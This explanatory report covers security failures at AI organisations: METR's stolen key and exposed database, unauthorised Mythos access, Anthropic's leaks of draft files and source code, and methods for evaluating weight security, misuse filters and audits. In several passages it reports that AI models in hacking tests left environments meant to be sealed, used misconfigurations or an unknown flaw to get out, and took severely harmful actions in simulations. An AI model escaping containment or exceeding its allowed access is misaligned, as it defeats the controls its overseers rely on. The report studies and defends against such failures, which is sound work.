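METR has had security failures too. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server with a public web address that was meant to require a Google login. METR (2026) reports that the application, which the researcher had built with AI, contained a fault that silently disabled the login. Engineers say that a control fails open when it breaks and lets everything through, as this login and the inspection device at Equifax both did.

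The server was open to anyone for several days. An attacker stole a key to METR's account for publicly available AI models and used it for three weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, or $29,000 a day.

The theft went unnoticed partly because METR often runs very large tests, so heavy usage looked normal. Staff were also used to spurious error messages about usage limits, and the internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that exceeded those limits. Because the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, there was no bill and no spending cap. An alert set at a typical company's level of spending would have caught the theft, but it would also have gone off during many of METR's legitimate tests.

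One control did limit the damage. METR keeps sensitive material separate from its general work, and this researcher had no access to it. The thief got a key to models that anyone can pay to use, and METR believes the incident exposed no sensitive information.

That separation was less complete than METR thought. In May, attackers probed its public systems for some time. At the time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases, and a bug made unpublished test results accessible. The database was supposed to hold results only from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive data had been added by mistake. METR took the service offline when it learned of the attackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent researcher later found and reported. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or read any private data.

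### Access through a contractor

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company would give it only to selected organisations. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a few people in a private online forum gained access without authorisation on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity.

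One member of the forum worked for a contractor that had access to Anthropic's systems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the basic claim is credible. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment, but it doesn't appear to have published the result of the investigation.

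*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive at another company, who thought a leak was bound to happen. About 40 companies had the model, and Lindner estimated that thousands of their employees could probably use it. His view of the leak is plausible, because small risks add up across thousands of people just as they do across a company's accounts. His conclusion that China must already have obtained the model doesn't follow, because this group's route depended on having a member who worked for a contractor.

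A breach at one supplier can also expose several customers. In autumn 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, exposed an access key belonging to the coding company Cursor. An attacker used the key to reach stored records, some containing more login details. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that a tampered program was then available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, and that up to 5,000 users may have received it. The breach has also been linked to data thefts at Uber and Notion.

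### Two accidental releases

In March 2026, Anthropic made internal material public twice in a week. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that almost 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Mythos, were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The system that stored files for Anthropic's website made every upload public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic secured the files after Fortune alerted it, and blamed human error in the configuration.

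Five days later, Fortune reported in a second story that Anthropic had accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, 2026). The company had uploaded the original code along with the finished program. The release contained no customer data, login details or model weights.

An outside researcher thought someone had skipped the normal release checks, but Anthropic said nobody had. If Anthropic is right, the checks ran and still let half a million lines of private code through, so the company needs different checks rather than a way to make the existing ones harder to skip. A similar release had exposed an early version of the same tool in February 2025, so any changes Anthropic made then were not enough to prevent another leak.

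### The same types of failure

These cases fit the classification used earlier for Equifax, Change Healthcare and Microsoft.

| Case | Assumption | Reality | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests | The models had no internet access | The connection was open | Misconfigured |
| Monitoring of those tests | Reviewing samples was enough | Most runs had no live monitoring | Installed in part |
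| METR's server | Visitors had to log in | A fault had disabled the login | Misconfigured |
| METR's usage | Staff would notice misuse | Error messages looked routine | Alarm unheeded |
| METR's database | It held only non-sensitive data | Some sensitive data was in it | Installed in part |
| Mythos Preview | Only approved users had access | A contractor's access let others in | Bypassed |
| Anthropic's website files | Drafts were private | Uploads were public by default | Misconfigured |
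| Claude Code | Releases left out the source code | One release included it | Misconfigured |
| OpenAI's test environment | The models couldn't get out | An unknown flaw let them out | Bypassed |

Some of these labels are uncertain, especially the one for Mythos, because Anthropic hasn't explained how the contractor's access worked. No case is clearly one of decay, but that may be because the accounts include little about each control's history. Anthropic doesn't say, for example, whether the test environments had ever been sealed.

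The security failures in the Anthropic and OpenAI tests call for different remedies. OpenAI's models defeated a boundary that was in place, so the limit was efficacy (e in the formula R = c × w × e). In the affected Anthropic environments, the boundary was missing, so the working share w was zero. Stronger isolation software would not have helped Anthropic if someone had still left the connection open, and a routine settings check would not have found OpenAI's unknown flaw.

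The misconfigurations at METR and Anthropic were also alike in leaving systems open that should have been closed. This kind of fault can last a long time because it doesn't stop anyone from working. Users will quickly report a login that rejects everyone, but they may never notice that it accepts everyone.

### What a few self-disclosed cases can support

These cases can't show how often such failures happen at AI companies. Anthropic appears so often partly because journalists pay close attention to it, and partly because it searched its records and published what it found. It began that search only after OpenAI's announcement. A company that never searched would have nothing to disclose, so ranking developers by their number of published incidents would penalise those that search hardest.

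The sample also over-represents failures that outsiders can see. Journalists found the website files, someone posted about the source code on X, and an independent researcher found METR's database bug. If a spy quietly copied a model's weights, the incident would be much less likely to appear in a list like this.

Even the figure of six in 141,006 runs is not a general rate, because it depends on how many tests had an open connection, how hard each test was, and how readily the model looked for another way to finish it. Later models may also behave differently. In Anthropic's simulated version of the software-package incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

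First accounts of incidents also change. Within six weeks, Anthropic had revised both the number of incidents and its explanation of them and, to its credit, published the revisions itself. Microsoft also had to correct its account of the stolen key. Before publishing its account, METR showed it to some of the AI companies it works with and made what it calls minor wording changes.

The cases show that organisations can make certain mistakes even when they have strong reasons to avoid them. Two specialist companies believed for months that test environments were sealed when they were not. A customer or regulator who is told that an environment has no internet access should therefore ask who tested that, and when.

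### What Anthropic and METR changed

Anthropic had already done a great deal of security work before the July discoveries. In April, it reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Some of the company's riskiest tests therefore ran without the improved controls.

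After the incidents, Anthropic paused its hacking tests, moved high-risk ones to stronger isolation and added a system that watches for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. It can block an action before it happens, end the test and alert a person. Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its own isolation software. The search found various misconfigurations that models had used, so such faults are evidently not limited to one partner, but none led to a compromise outside the test environment.

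METR now keeps its public applications on separate infrastructure, so a mistake in one should not expose internal data. It hired a security lead, added spending alerts where it could, and began monitoring for unusual key use. It also reviews applications before researchers put them online and has tried to eliminate the alerts that staff had learned to ignore. Calif, the security company that made the Java discovery, checked METR's findings on the stolen key and has since done more red-team work for it.

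Neither organisation has published results showing how much these changes reduce incidents, and it is probably too early to expect any.

Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to several practices. They should keep the test environment off the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, since models facing an impossible task are more likely to look for one elsewhere. Their instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access.

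These rules address the faults behind the incidents quite directly. But a partner's commitment to follow them is an attestation, and the original problem was that two companies believed something about an environment that neither had properly checked. The rules will help most if Anthropic tests its partners' environments or has someone else do it.

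## How AI security measures can be evaluated

Commitments to run safer tests need checking, and so do the other measures that protect AI models. Some are meant to stop outsiders and dishonest employees from stealing a model's weights or breaking into the systems that hold them. Others, called misuse safeguards, are meant to stop people with ordinary access from getting dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon.

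Measures against misuse and measures against theft of the model's weights need separate evaluation. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, so one theft can make every misuse safeguard useless. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that safeguards in the model offer no protection against theft of the weights. The available evidence also differs, because a developer can record and count attempts at misuse, but successful thefts of weights are rare and the victim may never notice one.

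### RAND's five security levels

The best-known framework for assessing the security of AI model weights comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation. RAND defines each of its five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to withstand, then lists the measures it thinks this requires. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
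|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | MFA, access logs, fairly regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
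| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The levels are based mainly on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for each class of attacker. If a class of attackers scored above 1 for a method, RAND included defences against that method in the corresponding level. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of opinion, not a mathematical average.

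RAND also looked for real cases of each attack method and found them for the vast majority. There is good evidence that these attacks happen, but much less evidence that the listed measures stop them. RAND did not compare thefts at organisations that meet SL3 with thefts at organisations that meet only SL2. It could hardly have done so, because it knew of only one or two cases in which a leading model had leaked.

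The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL3, the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts also agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones contribute most to security. A company that can afford only half of the SL3 measures therefore can't use the scale to decide which half to buy. Most lists of ordinary security controls have the same limitation.

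RAND acknowledges these limits and says its lists are not a complete standard. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a first version of a standard for that level, which it defines as security that "could plausibly thwart" the top states' most important operations. Herley's argument implies that the word "plausibly" is hard to avoid in such a definition.

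Some measures have firmer support than expert opinion. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and hardware lets only one gigabyte an hour leave the system that holds them, copying the weights will take at least 83 days, unless the thief can shrink the file or bypass the hardware. Even so, some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. The calculation doesn't show whether a company would notice the theft within 83 days, but the company could test this by staging a theft.

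Coverage matters even more for weights than for employees' accounts, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose a developer has 20 copies of a model, each with an independent 0.1% chance of theft in a year. The chance of losing at least one is about 2%. If one copy is on a forgotten server where its risk is 10%, the chance rises to almost 12%, even though the other 19 are as well protected as before. RAND warns that an extra, less secure copy can defeat an otherwise well-defended system.

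A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas weights are files that a company can count and restrict access to.

### Security in developers' safety frameworks

Many leading AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of 12 developers and lists model weight security among their common elements.

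These frameworks mostly don't commit developers to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the same 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could improve a lot by copying each other.

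Scores varied more for measures against theft than for any other kind of protection. Amazon scored 74%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and xAI and Naver zero. Companies did worse on showing that their measures were sufficient. Amazon scored highest on this, at 50%, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its measures. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outside verification, and each scored 25% for it.

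The assessment covers companies' written frameworks rather than their security in practice. Amazon did well partly because it wrote nearly three pages about its security, and a company with excellent security and a short framework would do badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They work for SaferAI, which helped the technology company G42 write the framework that came third.

The finding that no company set a measurable threshold for its misuse safeguards is harder to dismiss. A threshold could be, for example, that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round the safeguards may succeed. Without one, outsiders can't tell which test result would count as a failure. Companies may have a reason to stay vague, because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Such a law works better if it also requires companies' commitments to be specific.

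Google DeepMind's framework refers to RAND's levels and recommends security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on a model's capabilities. The blog ailabwatch objects that these are only recommendations and that outsiders have no way to hold the company to them.

Later frameworks are more complete but have some of the same gaps. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, found that these frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits.

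A widely repeated finding seems to show that AI companies neglect the security of model weights in particular. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that companies had fulfilled their voluntary commitment to weight security less than any other. It relies on *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government.

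For weight security, Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence of cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the average score was 17%. But the companies had never promised to publish this information, and they may have had good security reasons not to. Wang and colleagues also note that some of the 16 largely don't develop models. The scores show that at the end of 2024 outsiders couldn't tell whether most companies had kept their promise on weight security, but a low score doesn't mean that a company had broken it.

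Bengio and colleagues also cite an OECD analysis that bears more directly on effectiveness. It covered 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI risks. Few of them disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

### Measuring a misuse safeguard

Developers have much more opportunity to check the outcomes of misuse safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several of these safeguards, including training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers, and restricting who can use certain capabilities. The Forum also acknowledges their limits, noting for example that a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo a model's training to refuse.

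The formula R = c × w × e also applies to these safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons.

| Term | Question | Possible gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (c) | What share of dangerous use would pass through the filter? | Older models, exempted customers, the developer's own staff, downloadable models |
| Working share (w) | Is the filter running as designed? | A faulty update, a filter left off after a test, requests let through when it is overloaded |
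| Efficacy (e) | What share of dangerous requests does it stop when it works? | Wordings it doesn't recognise, attackers who keep trying |

A filter with an efficacy of 95% that covers 90% of dangerous use and works 99% of the time stops about 85% of dangerous use. Raising the efficacy to 99% would increase this to 88%, while covering all dangerous use would increase it to 94%. The advantage of full coverage is probably larger in practice, because people who want dangerous help will look for a model or account without the filter.

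Tests usually concern one released model, so it is easy to overlook what they don't cover. Gomez and colleagues note that outside assessments leave out most of the risks from companies' internal use of new models before release. Models that anyone can download are another gap, since users can remove or change the safeguards. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of such models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one had received all the kinds of evaluation the paper proposes, and most had received none.

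The working share should be the easiest term to measure. Every minute, a developer can send the filter a harmless test request that it should block, and raise an alarm if one gets through. The developer can also run the same test from every product and account type to reveal gaps in coverage.

Efficacy is the hardest to evaluate because it depends on how long attackers persist. Bengio and colleagues report AI developers' figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to bypass its safeguards. The success rate had been falling, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, each had a 6.7% chance, and an attacker with 100 tries would almost certainly succeed. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its model resisted 93% of attacks, even though attackers with ten tries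 got through half the time. These figures cover models released up to July 2025 and may be out of date, but the success rate still depends on the number of tries.

The response to a blocked attempt can matter as much as the block. If the developer suspends an account after three blocked attempts, the same attacker has only a 19% chance of success before losing the account. Suspension helps much less if the attacker can easily open another account. A useful test result would therefore give the share of attackers who succeed, rather than the share of messages blocked, and state their skill, the time they had and the number of accounts they could use.

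Published defences have often done far worse against testers who adapted their attacks than in their inventors' original tests. Those original tests typically use a fixed list of known attacks, which the inventors may have had in mind when they designed the defence. A real attacker studies the defence and looks for an attack that isn't on the list. Testers should therefore know how the defence works, have weeks to attack it and be rewarded for breaking it.

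A test should also count the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of 100 million harmless requests a day, it blocks 100,000 a day, including some from biologists doing ordinary work. The developer will then be under pressure to exempt customers, which lowers coverage. So a filter with slightly lower efficacy but far fewer false alarms may protect more in practice.

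### When layers of defence fail together

Any safeguard can fail, so developers use several, a strategy called defence in depth. This helps less if the safeguards fail at the same time.

Suppose a system has three layers, and each fails to stop 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks. Now suppose that half of each layer's failures come from one shared cause. That cause is present in 5% of attacks, and then all three layers fail. In the other 95%, each layer fails independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The chance that all three fail is

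0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ = 0.0501,

or about 5%. Each layer is exactly as good as before, but 50 times as many attacks get through. The table extends the example to the numbers of layers that RAND asks for.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if half of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 5.0% |

With a shared cause of this size, going from two layers to eight adds almost no protection. A shared cause that accounted for only 1% of each layer's failures would still make three layers fail together about twice as often as simple multiplication predicts. RAND is right to ask for *independent* layers, but a company that counts its layers without checking that they are independent may have much less protection than it thinks.

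A common-cause failure can start with a shared login system, an administrator who can switch off every layer, or a false belief, as in Anthropic's test environments. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends having several different supervisors judge an AI agent's actions, but warns that they may rely on the same wrong information, so their agreement doesn't establish safety. The attacker's skill can also be a shared cause. If one attacker in 20 is good enough to beat every layer, the result is the same 5%.

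Testing can help show whether the layers fail independently. In 1,000 simulated attacks on the three-layer system, all the layers should fail together about once if they are independent, and about 50 times if half of their failures share a cause. These results are easy to tell apart, but the developer has to record how every layer responds to every attack, including those an earlier layer has already stopped. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers test safeguards both singly and in combination, because parts that work well alone can still be vulnerable together.

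Simulated attacks will miss a shared cause of failure that doesn't arise during the test. A developer can look for such causes by listing what each layer depends on and then disabling those things one at a time in a safe copy of the system. If a single expired certificate or wrong network setting stops three layers, they are in effect only one layer of protection.

### Audits, checks, monitoring, reporting and insurance

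A developer can run all of these tests itself, but customers and governments then have to trust its account of the results. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the need for that trust, and each produces a different kind of evidence.

| Proposal | What it can establish | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Whether a developer's claims were true when the auditor looked | Scarce experts and access to secrets | Conclusions go out of date |
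| Check before each use | Whether certain conditions hold now | A short delay and upkeep of the checks | Misses anything nobody thought to check |
| Continuous monitoring | Whether something has gone wrong since the last check | Storage and people to review alerts | The monitor can fail unnoticed |
| Incident reporting | How often known failures happen | Staff time and bad publicity | Leaves out undetected failures |
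| Insurance | How large a risk an insurer with money at stake sees | Premiums and inspections | Too few past losses to set prices |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for audits. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which reflect how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, roughly the best of current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and look at the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. The paper calls for the leading developers to reach the second level soon, and says the third and fourth aren't feasible yet.

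Grading is a good idea, because "audited" can otherwise mean anything from reading a policy to attacking the system. But as with Cyber Essentials, even the highest grade wouldn't show how much harm the controls prevent. Audits would help more with this if auditors published failure rates from their own tests as well as a verdict on compliance.

Each higher level costs more, and qualified people are harder to find for it. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please it, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for research into other ways to pay auditors. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess or insure AI, which could gain from more auditing.

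A less obvious drawback is that auditors are themselves a security risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* and identified seven kinds of risk from giving outsiders access to a model, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen login details. They found that developers restrict access because they fear these risks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. The theft of METR's key suggests that this fear is reasonable. Google, which would have to grant such access, supported the project, but Hurel and colleagues still recommend letting evaluators in, with only the access each test needs and for a limited time. These limits would weaken some audits, because auditors who can see only what a test requires are less likely to find unexpected problems.

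Audits also go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company audited once a year might release three more before the next audit. They judge that findings about a model's behaviour expire fastest and cost the most to renew, while findings about how a company makes decisions last longest, so it makes sense to update different kinds of findings at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have a conclusion lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold.

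A check before each use is better than a yearly audit for settings that can change overnight. Lu proposes an independent verifier, a separate system that tests whether a control works. For example, it might try to reach the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. It would repeat the check whenever the settings changed. Such checks can be simple even if the AI system is complex, because testing whether an agent's network is closed doesn't require understanding the agent's plan.

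These checks can also take little computer time. A five-second connection test before each of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search would have taken about 196 hours in total. But as Lu notes, a successful check confirms only the conditions it covers.

Continuous monitoring can catch some of what the checks miss, but it takes computing power, storage and people to review the alerts. The developer also needs to test the monitoring itself, as the Equifax case showed. One way is to plant harmless violations at random times and count how many the monitor catches and how many a person acts on.

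Incident reports would show which kinds of failure happen and roughly how often. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes them in all three of the compliance schemes it outlines for AI developers. The first is a set of legally enforced government standards, with government testers who try to break in. The second would apply only to companies that sell AI to the US government, and the third is an industry certificate. Mitch, Malone and colleagues expect the legally enforced standards to provide the most security and impose the largest burden, and the industry certificate to provide the least security and impose the smallest burden. This judgement is plausible, but it is based on interviews and seven schemes in other industries, not on a measurement of breaches.

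Regulators should not count every report against the company that files it, because companies would then have less reason to search their records. The counts would be more comparable if every developer had to run the same search and report how many records it covered. Some details would have to stay confidential, at least until the company had fixed the fault.

Insurers have a financial reason to inspect developers and to charge careless ones more, which could improve security. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the first effect outweighs the second. Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. Ordinary market pressure does little to prevent these, and a company that causes more damage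 than it can pay for won't bear the full cost.

Trout doesn't expect this to happen by itself, because insurers may underprice risks to win customers or settle for superficial checks. Trout proposes that governments require AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers own. This insurer would have the expertise to inspect the developers and no competitors to undercut it. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

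Insurance for AI developers would be hard to price. Insurers still struggle to measure differences in ordinary cyber risk, even with thousands of policyholders and claims to learn from. An insurer of a few AI developers might go for decades without a catastrophic claim, so it would have to set premiums using audits and tests. Insurance would then add an incentive to act on the results, and perhaps money for more audits and tests, but it couldn't replace them.

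### Advantages and limits of measurement at AI developers

AI developers are in some ways much better placed to measure their controls than the hospitals and manufacturers in earlier studies. They log nearly everything on their services, and they can randomly assign different versions of a safeguard to different accounts. To detect a halving of an outcome that affects 1% of accounts, a trial needs about 4,700 accounts in each group, which a large service could provide within minutes. If the outcome affects one user in a million, the trial needs 47 million users in each group, which a service with 100 million users could just about provide.

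A developer could test its filter against biological weapons by randomly assigning users to one of two versions that it believes to be equally good, or by introducing a stricter version to users in random order. No responsible developer would switch the filter off for half of its users. A developer could also randomise measures for its own staff, such as warnings on emails or the way it asks them to approve access to model weights.

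Such trials would still have to account for displacement, since an attacker blocked in one group can open a new account and land in the other. If the filter itself decides which requests count as harmful, the results will leave out every harmful request it misses. Someone would therefore have to review a random sample of traffic from both groups by another method, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy. Even a perfect trial would measure dangerous answers, not injuries or deaths, and most people who get a dangerous answer will probably never act on it.

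There are too few companies to use this approach for weight theft. Suppose that ten developers go three years without a theft. Those 30 developer-years would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk of up to 9.5% for each developer. At that rate, at least one of the ten would probably lose its weights within the next year. More developers or more years of data would narrow the range, but by then the models, controls and attackers would have changed.

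The calculation also assumes that developers notice thefts, which is doubtful if the thief is a state. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state can also spend years targeting one company, recruit an employee or use a flaw that nobody else knows about.

Practice thefts can partly substitute for evidence from real attacks, which could take years to gather. RAND's list for SL4 includes both automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. If a developer's security team catches all of 30 realistic attempts, it may still be missing up to 9.5% of them. If it catches all of 300, it may be missing up to about 1%, provided that the attempts differ enough to count as separate tests. This would be strong evidence about thieves as capable as the testers, but it would leave the risk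 from a more capable state largely unmeasured.
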